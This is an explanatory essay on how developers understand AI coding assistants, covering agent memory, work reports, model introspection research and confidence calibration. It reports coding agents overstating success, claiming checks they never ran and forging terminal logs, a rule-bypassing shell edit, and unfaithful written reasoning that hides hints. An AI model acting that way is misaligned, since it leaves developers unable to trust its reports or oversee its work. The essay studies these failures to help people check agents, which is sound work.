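### What a prompt reveals about a belief

A prompt is only indirect evidence of what someone believes. A person who asks the assistant to run a program may expect it to do so, may be testing whether it can, or may have pasted in a homework question without thinking. The researchers marked 17.6% of the labelled conversations as possible coursework. Based on the site that hosted the chatbot, WildChat's creators think most of its users were connected with the IT community. The users were anonymous, so nobody knows how many were developers.

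People debugging a program often asked whether it would "work", or told the assistant to remove every error. Taken literally, these requests require running the program, because problems such as a missing package may not be apparent from the code. They may also be a casual way to ask for a careful reading. The raters could not agree on what the requests implied, so the researchers also left them out of the 84 conversations about running code. The difference affects reliance, because a developer who treats "yes, this will work" as a test result has less reason to test the program.

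### Agents that can run code

Many current products can browse, run code and remember, so several of these beliefs would now be correct for those products, but not for others. A developer may use a coding agent at work that runs the test suite, and at home a chat window that can't run anything.

Even when an agent can run code, it may not have run the right check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real sessions between developers and agents. In a random sample of 435 agents' work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so the percentage is not the share of fixes that failed.

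The researchers separately examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, a developer reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded every piece of SQL that began with a comment, and every piece did. A developer who checked only that the agent had changed the code would have missed the problem. Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with each disputed report.

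Some agents also produce false evidence. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures in coding agents, counted 86 incidents in which an agent claimed an action or investigation without evidence of having done it, and 53 in which it forged evidence such as terminal logs. In another 50, the agent gave false assurance. One agent, for example, called code ready for production although it had 16 serious SQL injection vulnerabilities. Because the study counted reported incidents, its figures don't measure how often such failures happen. The incidents are still a good reason for developers to read the log in the terminal itself rather than a copy in the agent's reply.

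Many developers already distrust these reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood how agents behave, yet 62.6% doubted that agents did what they claimed. The interviews suggest this is because people were confident about what they could see and much less sure about the rest. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Most survey respondents said they reviewed changes by hand (73.9%) or read logs and reasoning traces (67.0%), although people may overstate how carefully they check.

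### How people picture an agent's memory

Memory is harder to inspect than a test run. What a system remembers also depends on the product, as Lin points out, and this varies even among coding agents. Ark, a research prototype described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), starts each run with an empty memory. But Cursor, Claude Code and Codex save memories automatically, according to *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

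Users have very different beliefs about how memory features work. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27 about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted for only one conversation. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data, or that the system summarised what they wrote and kept selected points. Many admitted they didn't really know. Those who thought memory lasted for only one conversation would open a new chat to get rid of a bad instruction, which may not work if the product has saved it.

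A user may not know that a chatbot has saved information from their conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory and found that the system had created 96% of them without a detectable request from the user. A developer who mentions a temporary workaround in one project may therefore see it reappear in another.

Even professional developers can have trouble telling what an agent remembers and how it uses those memories. Before building MemoSync, a tool for managing an agent's memory, its designers interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents and went through their logs and configuration files with them. Eleven could not tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered but had no independent way to check that its answer was complete. One opened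 Codex's memory list and found more than a thousand lines.

The designers then ran an experiment with 132 people who had used AI coding assistants. Each person built parts of two web applications over four sessions, using the same agent with one of three kinds of memory. After each session, participants rated how fully they thought the agent remembered each stored item.

| Kind of memory | Accuracy about stored content | Task score |
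|---|---|---|
| Text file shared with the agent | 76.2% | 51.1% |
| Automatic memory | 87.1% | 47.7% |
| MemoSync, with the user reviewing changes | 93.6% | 59.8% |

The accuracy scores measure only how much participants underestimated the agent's memory, because the agent had stored every item in full. Someone who assumed that it remembered everything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people expect an agent to follow a rule that it has lost, which would be the more dangerous mistake for a developer who stops checking whether the agent follows it.

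A more accurate understanding of the agent's memory also didn't always lead to better software. People with a shared file could read all of it, yet they judged its contents least accurately. They still scored higher than the automatic group, and the researchers suspect this is because the file kept details that automatic summaries lost. MemoSync also changed which memories the agent received, so its higher task score can't be attributed to users' beliefs alone.

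### Access that people underestimate

WildChat's users expected too much of a system without tools, but people can also underestimate what an agent can do. A developer who doesn't know that an agent can run the tests may run them by hand and paste in the results, which is a mild form of under-reliance. Underestimating what an agent can access is more serious, because it can lead a developer to leave the agent unsupervised with access to files or credentials.

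Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public GitHub reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In five, the person did not know about something the agent or tool could do. For example, one user's sign-in email address entered the model's context and ended up in ten local commits. In 17 others, a control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered. One developer had put safety rules in project subfolders, but the rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one tool. The agent edited files through shell commands, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. Yan chose well-documented cases and classified them alone, so the counts describe these 30 episodes and not coding agents in general.

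People can also lose track of where a tool sends their data. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 chatbot users to go through a hotel booking and draw where their information went. Gemini's hotel search came from Google itself, while ChatGPT's came from Expedia. Participants had a simpler picture of the ChatGPT arrangement and trusted it more, even though it involved a second company. They were not recruited as developers, and the products have changed since. But a developer who connects an outside service to a coding agent can also forget that the service receives data.

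O'Brien and colleagues recommend that products show, outside the conversation, which abilities they have and which common ones they lack. If a product doesn't, a developer can test for an ability by asking for something the model is very unlikely to guess. One WildChat user asked the assistant to call a random function that would return a number from 1 to 8. The assistant reported a 3, which it could have made up, and later called its numbers "purely hypothetical examples". A better test of web access is to put a random six-digit number on a new page and ask the assistant to read it. An assistant that can't open the page has one chance in a million of guessing the number.

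## What a model's account of its own workings is worth

A developer can easily check whether an assistant has read a number from a web page, but will find it much harder to check its reply to "Why did you delete this function?" The assistant will almost always give a reason, usually a sensible one, but the developer has no record of the model's internal activity to compare it with.

A developer who asks why a model wrote some code could want a justification for the code or an account of what caused the model to write it. Suppose a developer asks why a new function takes a lock, and the assistant replies that two threads write to the same list. The developer can easily check this justification by reading the code, and it may be correct whatever happened inside the model. But reading the code can't confirm that this is why the model added the lock. The model might have added it because a similar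 function higher up in the file has one. A developer who mistakes a good justification for the actual cause may fix the wrong thing, for example by rewriting a line of the prompt that had no effect on the output.

### Carrying the one

The text that models learn from is full of people explaining what they did, in code reviews, commit messages and maths textbooks. A model that has learned to predict this text can produce a typical explanation for deleting a function, even one it never touched. But those explanations describe how people work, so pretraining gives a model hardly any practice at describing its own computation.

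Simple addition shows the difference. In the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that also found planning in verse, Anthropic traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit exactly. Suppose the estimate only narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. Since 6 plus 9 ends in 5, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method children learn at school, which involves carrying the 1. The researchers had found a different method inside the model. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums without that guidance.

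A mistake might not expose the false explanation either. If the rough path's result were ten too low, Claude would answer 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry the 1. Someone who believed Claude's account would wrongly conclude that Claude had forgotten to carry.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a May 2026 paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an even less familiar method in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Llama uses an "addition module" in layer 18 for ordinary sums and also for questions about days and months. To find the month six months after August, Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 back into February.

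The module represents each number by its remainders after division, which appear as positions on circles in the model's internal activity. To add 6 and 8, it adds the remainders on each circle separately:

| Circle | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide by 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Divide by 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The numbers 4, 14 and 24 all leave these remainders, but they fall at different points on a larger circle, for division by 100. Goodfire suspects that the large circle is imprecise, so the model needs the small ones to distinguish 14 from 13 or 15. Claude similarly combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

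When the researchers changed the module's output while Llama was answering a question about months, Llama's answer changed too. To get this effect, they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and they call their account incomplete. They studied how Llama calculates and did not test how it explains its calculations. But people don't usually count months by adding remainders on several circles, so if Llama copied its explanation from human text, that explanation would almost certainly be wrong.

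### What written reasoning leaves out

A reasoning model writes its steps before its answer, so the steps can influence the answer. They can also accurately describe how the model reached it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for a calculation that involved the square root of 0.64, they found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that Claude had written down. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they found no trace. Their tools miss a lot, so the missing trace alone is weak evidence that Claude didn't do the calculation. Better evidence came from a version of the task with a hint about the answer, in which Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

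Researchers also use hints to test faithfulness without looking inside the model. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), studies from 2023 found that written reasoning often rationalises an answer the model reached another way, and a 2025 study found that reasoning models rarely mention the hints that influence them.

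A 2026 experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, described in the same paper, suggests how much a model's written reasoning omits. The researchers trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read all of the reasoning. Probes applied afterwards did better than the second model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates the internal activity behind each written token into words, layer by layer. A classifier then uses the result to flag unfaithful reasoning. Developers who use a model through a commercial API can't normally see this internal activity.

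A coding agent's reasoning can therefore be useful for what it mentions, but the absence of a factor doesn't show much about whether it influenced the agent. If an old comment in a file wrongly attributes a bug to the parser, the comment may lead the agent to suspect the parser without appearing in the reasoning.

These tests measure what models volunteer. A model that leaves out a hint might still be able to report it if asked. To find out what models can report about themselves, researchers have to ask them and check the answers against independent measurements.

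### Privileged access

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection only if the description is accurate and depends on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it probably learned the phrase in training. The link between the state and the description must also be internal to the model. If a model infers from its own strange replies that someone has manipulated it, it is using evidence that any reader of the replies has.

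The missing element is what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to rely on your expression or what you tell them.

Aoki and colleagues also describe an apparent case of introspection that failed this test. After writing a sentence, a model had correctly reported whether its sampling temperature was high or low. But when researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, it usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and when they asked for a "factual" one, it usually reported a low temperature. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

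Developers can run the same check by pasting the transcript into a different model and asking it why the first one made a certain change. If the second model's explanation is just as convincing, the first model's explanation is not evidence that it has special knowledge of its own workings.

### Predicting its own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison with an outsider as an experiment. They asked models about replies the models had not yet given. For example, a model was given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and had to name the second character of its own continuation. If it would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

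Without special training, models did little better than someone who always gave the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a different model on the same behaviour, so that the outsider had a fair chance to learn it. On new sets of prompts, each model predicted itself better than the outsider did:

| Model whose behaviour was the target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
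|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. More training data didn't remove it, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without giving it any more questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

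Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model would work out internally that it would write "Fuji", then read off the second letter. This would be a limited kind of privileged access, covering what the model was about to write but not why. Self-simulation would also explain why the method failed for longer outputs. The models could not usefully predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or even the length of a reply.

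They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when someone pushed back, which matters more to developers. Llama predicted its own responses to questions such as "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

More recent models may need no special training to predict themselves. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Introspect-Bench, a set of tasks such as predicting a particular word of their next reply or working out which of several similar questions had produced a reply. On average, the models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). In another test, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without written reasoning, how it would decide moral dilemmas after reasoning about them. Its predictions matched its eventual decisions more closely than its immediate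 answers did, so it wasn't simply reporting its first reaction.

This supports Binder and colleagues, but the comparison with other models is less strict, because those models were not trained on the behaviour they had to predict. A model may also predict another well just because they are similar. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for this similarity and found no sign that models had special access to their own knowledge of language, though the models it tested were fairly small.

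### Reporting learned preferences

Predicting a reply is different from knowing what produced it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to the developer's "why" by giving models preferences that the researchers had invented. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat. Each shopper scored an option by a formula:

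score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here each x is a feature of the option, such as ceiling height, and each w is the weight the shopper gives it. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and ignores everything else. A flat with scaled values of 0.9 for height and 0.7 for area scores 72 − 28 = 44. A flat with values of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 40 − 8 = 32, so Macbeth chooses the first. The weights were random, so a model could not infer them from what people usually like, and they never appeared in the training examples.

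After this training, the researchers used new choices to estimate the models' actual weights, and asked the models in separate conversations to report them. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was close to zero for the original versions of the models, which had never seen the shoppers' choices. When the researchers also trained the models to report the weights correctly for some shoppers, the correlations for the other shoppers rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result the researchers knew of for people reporting their own weights was about 0.80.

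A correlation of 0.54 means that the actual weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the reported ones (0.54²). That is still far better than chance, and the models could not have inferred the weights by reading their own choices, because each conversation was separate. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught a model both to choose high ceilings and to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them. The description would then be accurate without depending on whatever produces the choices, which researchers call a causal bypass. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), training models on cases in which someone has altered the internal signal makes causal bypass less common.

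Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the connection between choices and reports inside Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They compared two stages of the same training:

| Training step | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model already followed its preferences well but described them badly. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose equally well but never became good at describing their choices. A model can therefore perform a task reliably and still give an inaccurate account of how it does so.

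The researchers then made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate self-reporter and one inaccurate one, and measured which parts of each model mattered for choosing and which for reporting. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both kinds of model. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that a model can describe a preference if training has stored it in an early enough layer for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. The result is good evidence that some self-reports draw on the same internal information as the behaviour they describe, at least for preferences that researchers have trained into a model.

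### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added patterns to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activity produced by the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern while the model answered a prompt explaining that researchers might inject a "thought". The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so the model couldn't tell from the text whether there had been one.

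Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. A trial counted only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word for the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting concepts also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so it hadn't simply become more agreeable.

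These rates make a positive report much more informative than a denial. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. If half of the trials include an injection, a positive report makes an injection about 87% likely even at that 3% rate (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03)). After a denial, an injection is still about 44% likely, assuming no false alarms (0.80 / (0.80 + 1)). In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", Claude denied noticing anything and immediately added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

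Correct reports also contained details that nobody could verify. Claude described "dust" as feeling "artificially prominent", which may just be how people write about intrusive thoughts. The experiment supports only what Claude said about whether something was there and which concept it was. The prompt also helped by telling Claude what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

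Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the situation of a developer asking a model about an earlier output. Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's internal activity before the reply, Claude said the word was intentional. So a model's account of an earlier output can sometimes depend partly on traces of its earlier internal activity, not only on the visible text. The experiment also shows that someone who alters those traces can make the model give a false account.

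### Alarm or introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that results like these don't yet establish introspection. They hold that introspection requires both privileged access and what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own internal states as well as using them.

Singh and colleagues compare introspection in language models with reflection in programming. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values, such as an object's type, and act on it. Similarly, a language model always uses its internal activity. The question is whether it also represents facts about that activity, such as "this thought isn't mine". Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever total activity passes a threshold. The rule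 could be very accurate without representing the alteration it reports, just as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without representing a fire.

They first re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better, so the experiments didn't demonstrate that the models had privileged access to that activity. In one experiment, the labels described how strongly a model held to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted that fact. Llama 3 70B had predicted one set of labels with 46% accuracy. A classifier given only representations of the words "France" and "Rome", from before the model had processed them in context, reached 50%.

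Lindsey's experiment does require privileged access, because the injection isn't in the text. Singh and colleagues object that it doesn't show whether a model detects a change to its internal activity or only that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected injections much as Claude did, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart, and nor could Gemma 3 27B. Singh and colleagues say that four of the five models they tested confused the two, but one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection, so it hadn't shown that it could detect one.

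The test with only two answers is a little unfair to the models. If a model is told in the prompt that it is obsessed with bread and can answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", the first answer is understandable. The results with three answers are more convincing. Even so, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. They leave open whether models can introspect, and conclude only that detecting injections doesn't prove it. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

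Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that models detect injections but doubt that they know what they have detected. They injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models. The results depended heavily on the layer:

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
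| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partly identified the injected concepts, their wrong answers should have been related to those concepts. Instead, they seem to have detected that something was wrong and filled in a common, concrete word. Even when they named the right concept, they may not have identified it, because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it anyway.

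Their controls also show that an injection can easily produce a false "yes". At one setting, Qwen answered "yes" in 29% of coherent replies when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. But at some layers it reported its own injections more often than it answered "yes" to any of these other questions, and Lederman and Mahowald base their conclusion on those layers.

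*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the detection works in Gemma 3 27B. Features that the paper calls gates push the model towards answering "no". An injected concept activates many other features that each contribute a little evidence of something unusual and together suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended largely on other parts of the model in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

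The mechanism comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported injections about as often when there were none (42.3%) as when there were. Post-training also seems to suppress some correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the model's general tendency to refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs of the same suppression in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It detected 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. A model's statement that it has no access to its internal states may therefore be a trained response, and is no more reliable than a vivid description of those states.

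This work makes it hard to dismiss the detections as a tendency to agree. The models respond to an internal change through an internal mechanism. But that mechanism, in which features add up evidence of something unusual and switch off a default "no", is much like the alarm that Singh and colleagues describe. So the evidence supports a narrow kind of privileged access but does not prove second-order computation.

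Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give another reason not to generalise. They altered a model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The finished base version of OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when they altered the first layer and 37.7% when they altered a slightly later one, compared with 11.1% by chance. A simple probe that read the model's activity at the end of the prompt reached 99.1%, and 37.2% even in an untrained network with random weights. Altering the activity evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find. A model that can report such a trace may still be unable to report a subtler influence, such as the effect of a variable name on its choice of algorithm. A model can also fail to report a trace that is present. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, also found that probes could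 recover information about an intervention when the model's own reports were unreliable.

### Which questions to ask a model

Some questions about a model's behaviour are worth asking, especially when a developer can check the answer cheaply:

| Question | What the answer is worth | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which instruction in this conversation conflicts with my request? | Good evidence if it quotes text | Find the quoted text |
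| Which of these two libraries do you usually choose? | Some evidence | Offer the choice many times in new sessions |
| How will you handle this long migration? | Weak evidence of what it will do | Run a trial on a copy |
| Will you pay closer attention from now on? | Almost none | Measure later errors |
| Why did you write this particular line? | A guess to test | Change the supposed cause and run it again |

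Questions about visible text are the safest to ask a model because it can answer them by rereading the text, as a colleague could, without introspection. Gemma, for example, could nearly always tell that its instructions conflicted, even when it had drifted from English into French. The model's answer is much less useful if the developer can't see the text, as in the "Super Prompt" thread.

The evidence that models can report their own tendencies is better than many sceptics would expect, but it is uneven. Besides the preferences of the invented shoppers, Plunkett and colleagues tested preferences that the models already had. Without training in self-report, the correlations between reported and actual preference weights were 0.46 and 0.40. A developer could use a model's self-report to decide what to test first, but should rely on the test. Binder and colleagues point out that, for their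 own tasks, anyone who wants to know what a model would do can simply run it.

To keep a promise to be more careful, a model would have to change how it processes text, and there is little sign that it can do so on request. Aoki and colleagues had four open-weight models repeat a fixed sentence up to 50 times and try to raise a score that depended on a hidden feature of their internal activity, such as how positively they represented the sentence. The models did not raise the score consistently, and any effects were small. An instruction such as "list every file that uses this function before you edit it" is more useful than a promise because it changes the text the model works from.

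None of these experiments shows that a model can identify the cause of one ordinary output. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted a concept, trained in a preference or measured behaviour over many trials. A developer looking at one strange line of code has no known answer to check the model's explanation against. The kind of cause the developer has in mind may not even exist. If a model gives two function names probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the software randomly picks the less likely one, the model's activity can explain the probabilities but not why that name was picked over the other.

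An explanation can still suggest an experiment. Suppose an agent calls an outdated method, and its explanation points to an example in the project's README. The developer can run the same task repeatedly with and without the example. If the outdated method appears in 18 of 20 runs with the example and 2 of 20 without it, the example is very probably a cause. If it appears in 18 of 20 runs either way, the explanation was wrong.

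## Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

A developer who can't find out why a model wrote a line of code may still hope to learn how likely the line is to be right. Two opposite folk theories about this are common. Some developers believe the model has no idea whether it is right, because it produces true and false statements in the same way, so they ignore its expressions of confidence. Others believe the model would mention any doubts, as a considerate colleague would, so they take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

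Both theories are wrong about current models, but the second is more dangerous. Models contain some information about when they are likely to be wrong, though more for factual questions than for code, and much of it never appears in the text the developer reads.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions about a software library, has it state its confidence in each answer, and then checks the answers against the documentation:

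| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 75% of the time when it states 75%. This one is overconfident in the top two rows. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row:

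ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where n is the number of answers in a row and N is the total. Here it is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.17.

The model could reduce its ECE to zero by stating 64% every time, since 64 of the 100 answers are correct. But then its confidence wouldn't help the developer decide which answers to look up. That requires discrimination, meaning confidence that tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model in the table has an AUC of only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

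Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a confidence signal that was well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. They compared signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 factual and maths questions. After rescaling, the models' stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But stated confidence stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%. Agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it was more useful despite its worse ECE.

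### Why Claude declines, and why it sometimes invents

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found part of a mechanism that controls whether the model answers a question. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

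Claude declines to answer by default, because the format of a conversation with an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question is. An unfamiliar name activates them more strongly. A name that Claude recognises instead activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow Claude to answer.

The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. Anthropic reports that Claude then quite consistently made up the claim that Batkin plays chess. When the researchers suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

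The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised the name, although it didn't have the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It declined without any suppression when they asked about a less famous researcher.

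The same problem may arise with software. A model might decline a question about a library it has never seen, but invent an option for a popular one because the name is familiar. This is an analogy, since the study tested people's names. The researchers' account is also incomplete. They often had to change the features by large amounts to get an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

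Still, the experiments contradict the theory that a model has no information about what it knows. That theory better fits a model without post-training. When the researchers gave Claude the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue outside a conversation, it wrote "Pickleball".

### What training does to confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities it gave its tokens, by training a probe on its internal activity, or by asking it how sure it is. Much of this work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters.

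On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model gave to the options closely matched how often they were correct. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. This also worked fairly well when the prompt included examples, but without them the probability usually stayed near 50%.

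Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. A model trained to do this only on trivia had an AUC of 0.69 when predicting its success at writing Python functions. When the training included Python tasks, the AUC rose to 0.88. A confidence signal that works for one kind of task may therefore work much worse for another.

Most of these models had only been pretrained. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on a test of general knowledge. Post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.22.

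One likely reason models are overconfident is the way companies score them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.1, so guessing is better than declining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the guess would have an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and declining would be better. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested several ways of rewarding three small models and found the most overconfidence when the reward depended only on being correct.

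Post-training doesn't have to leave a model overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning damaged a small Qwen model's calibration and that further supervised training restored it. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of their own post-trained models just by raising the temperature to 2.5, which turns a 99% preference between two options into about 86%. But with two options, this keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't make the wrong ones easier to pick out.

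Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. A developer can therefore get a less inflated estimate by pasting the answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right, but this may lower confidence in correct and incorrect answers alike.

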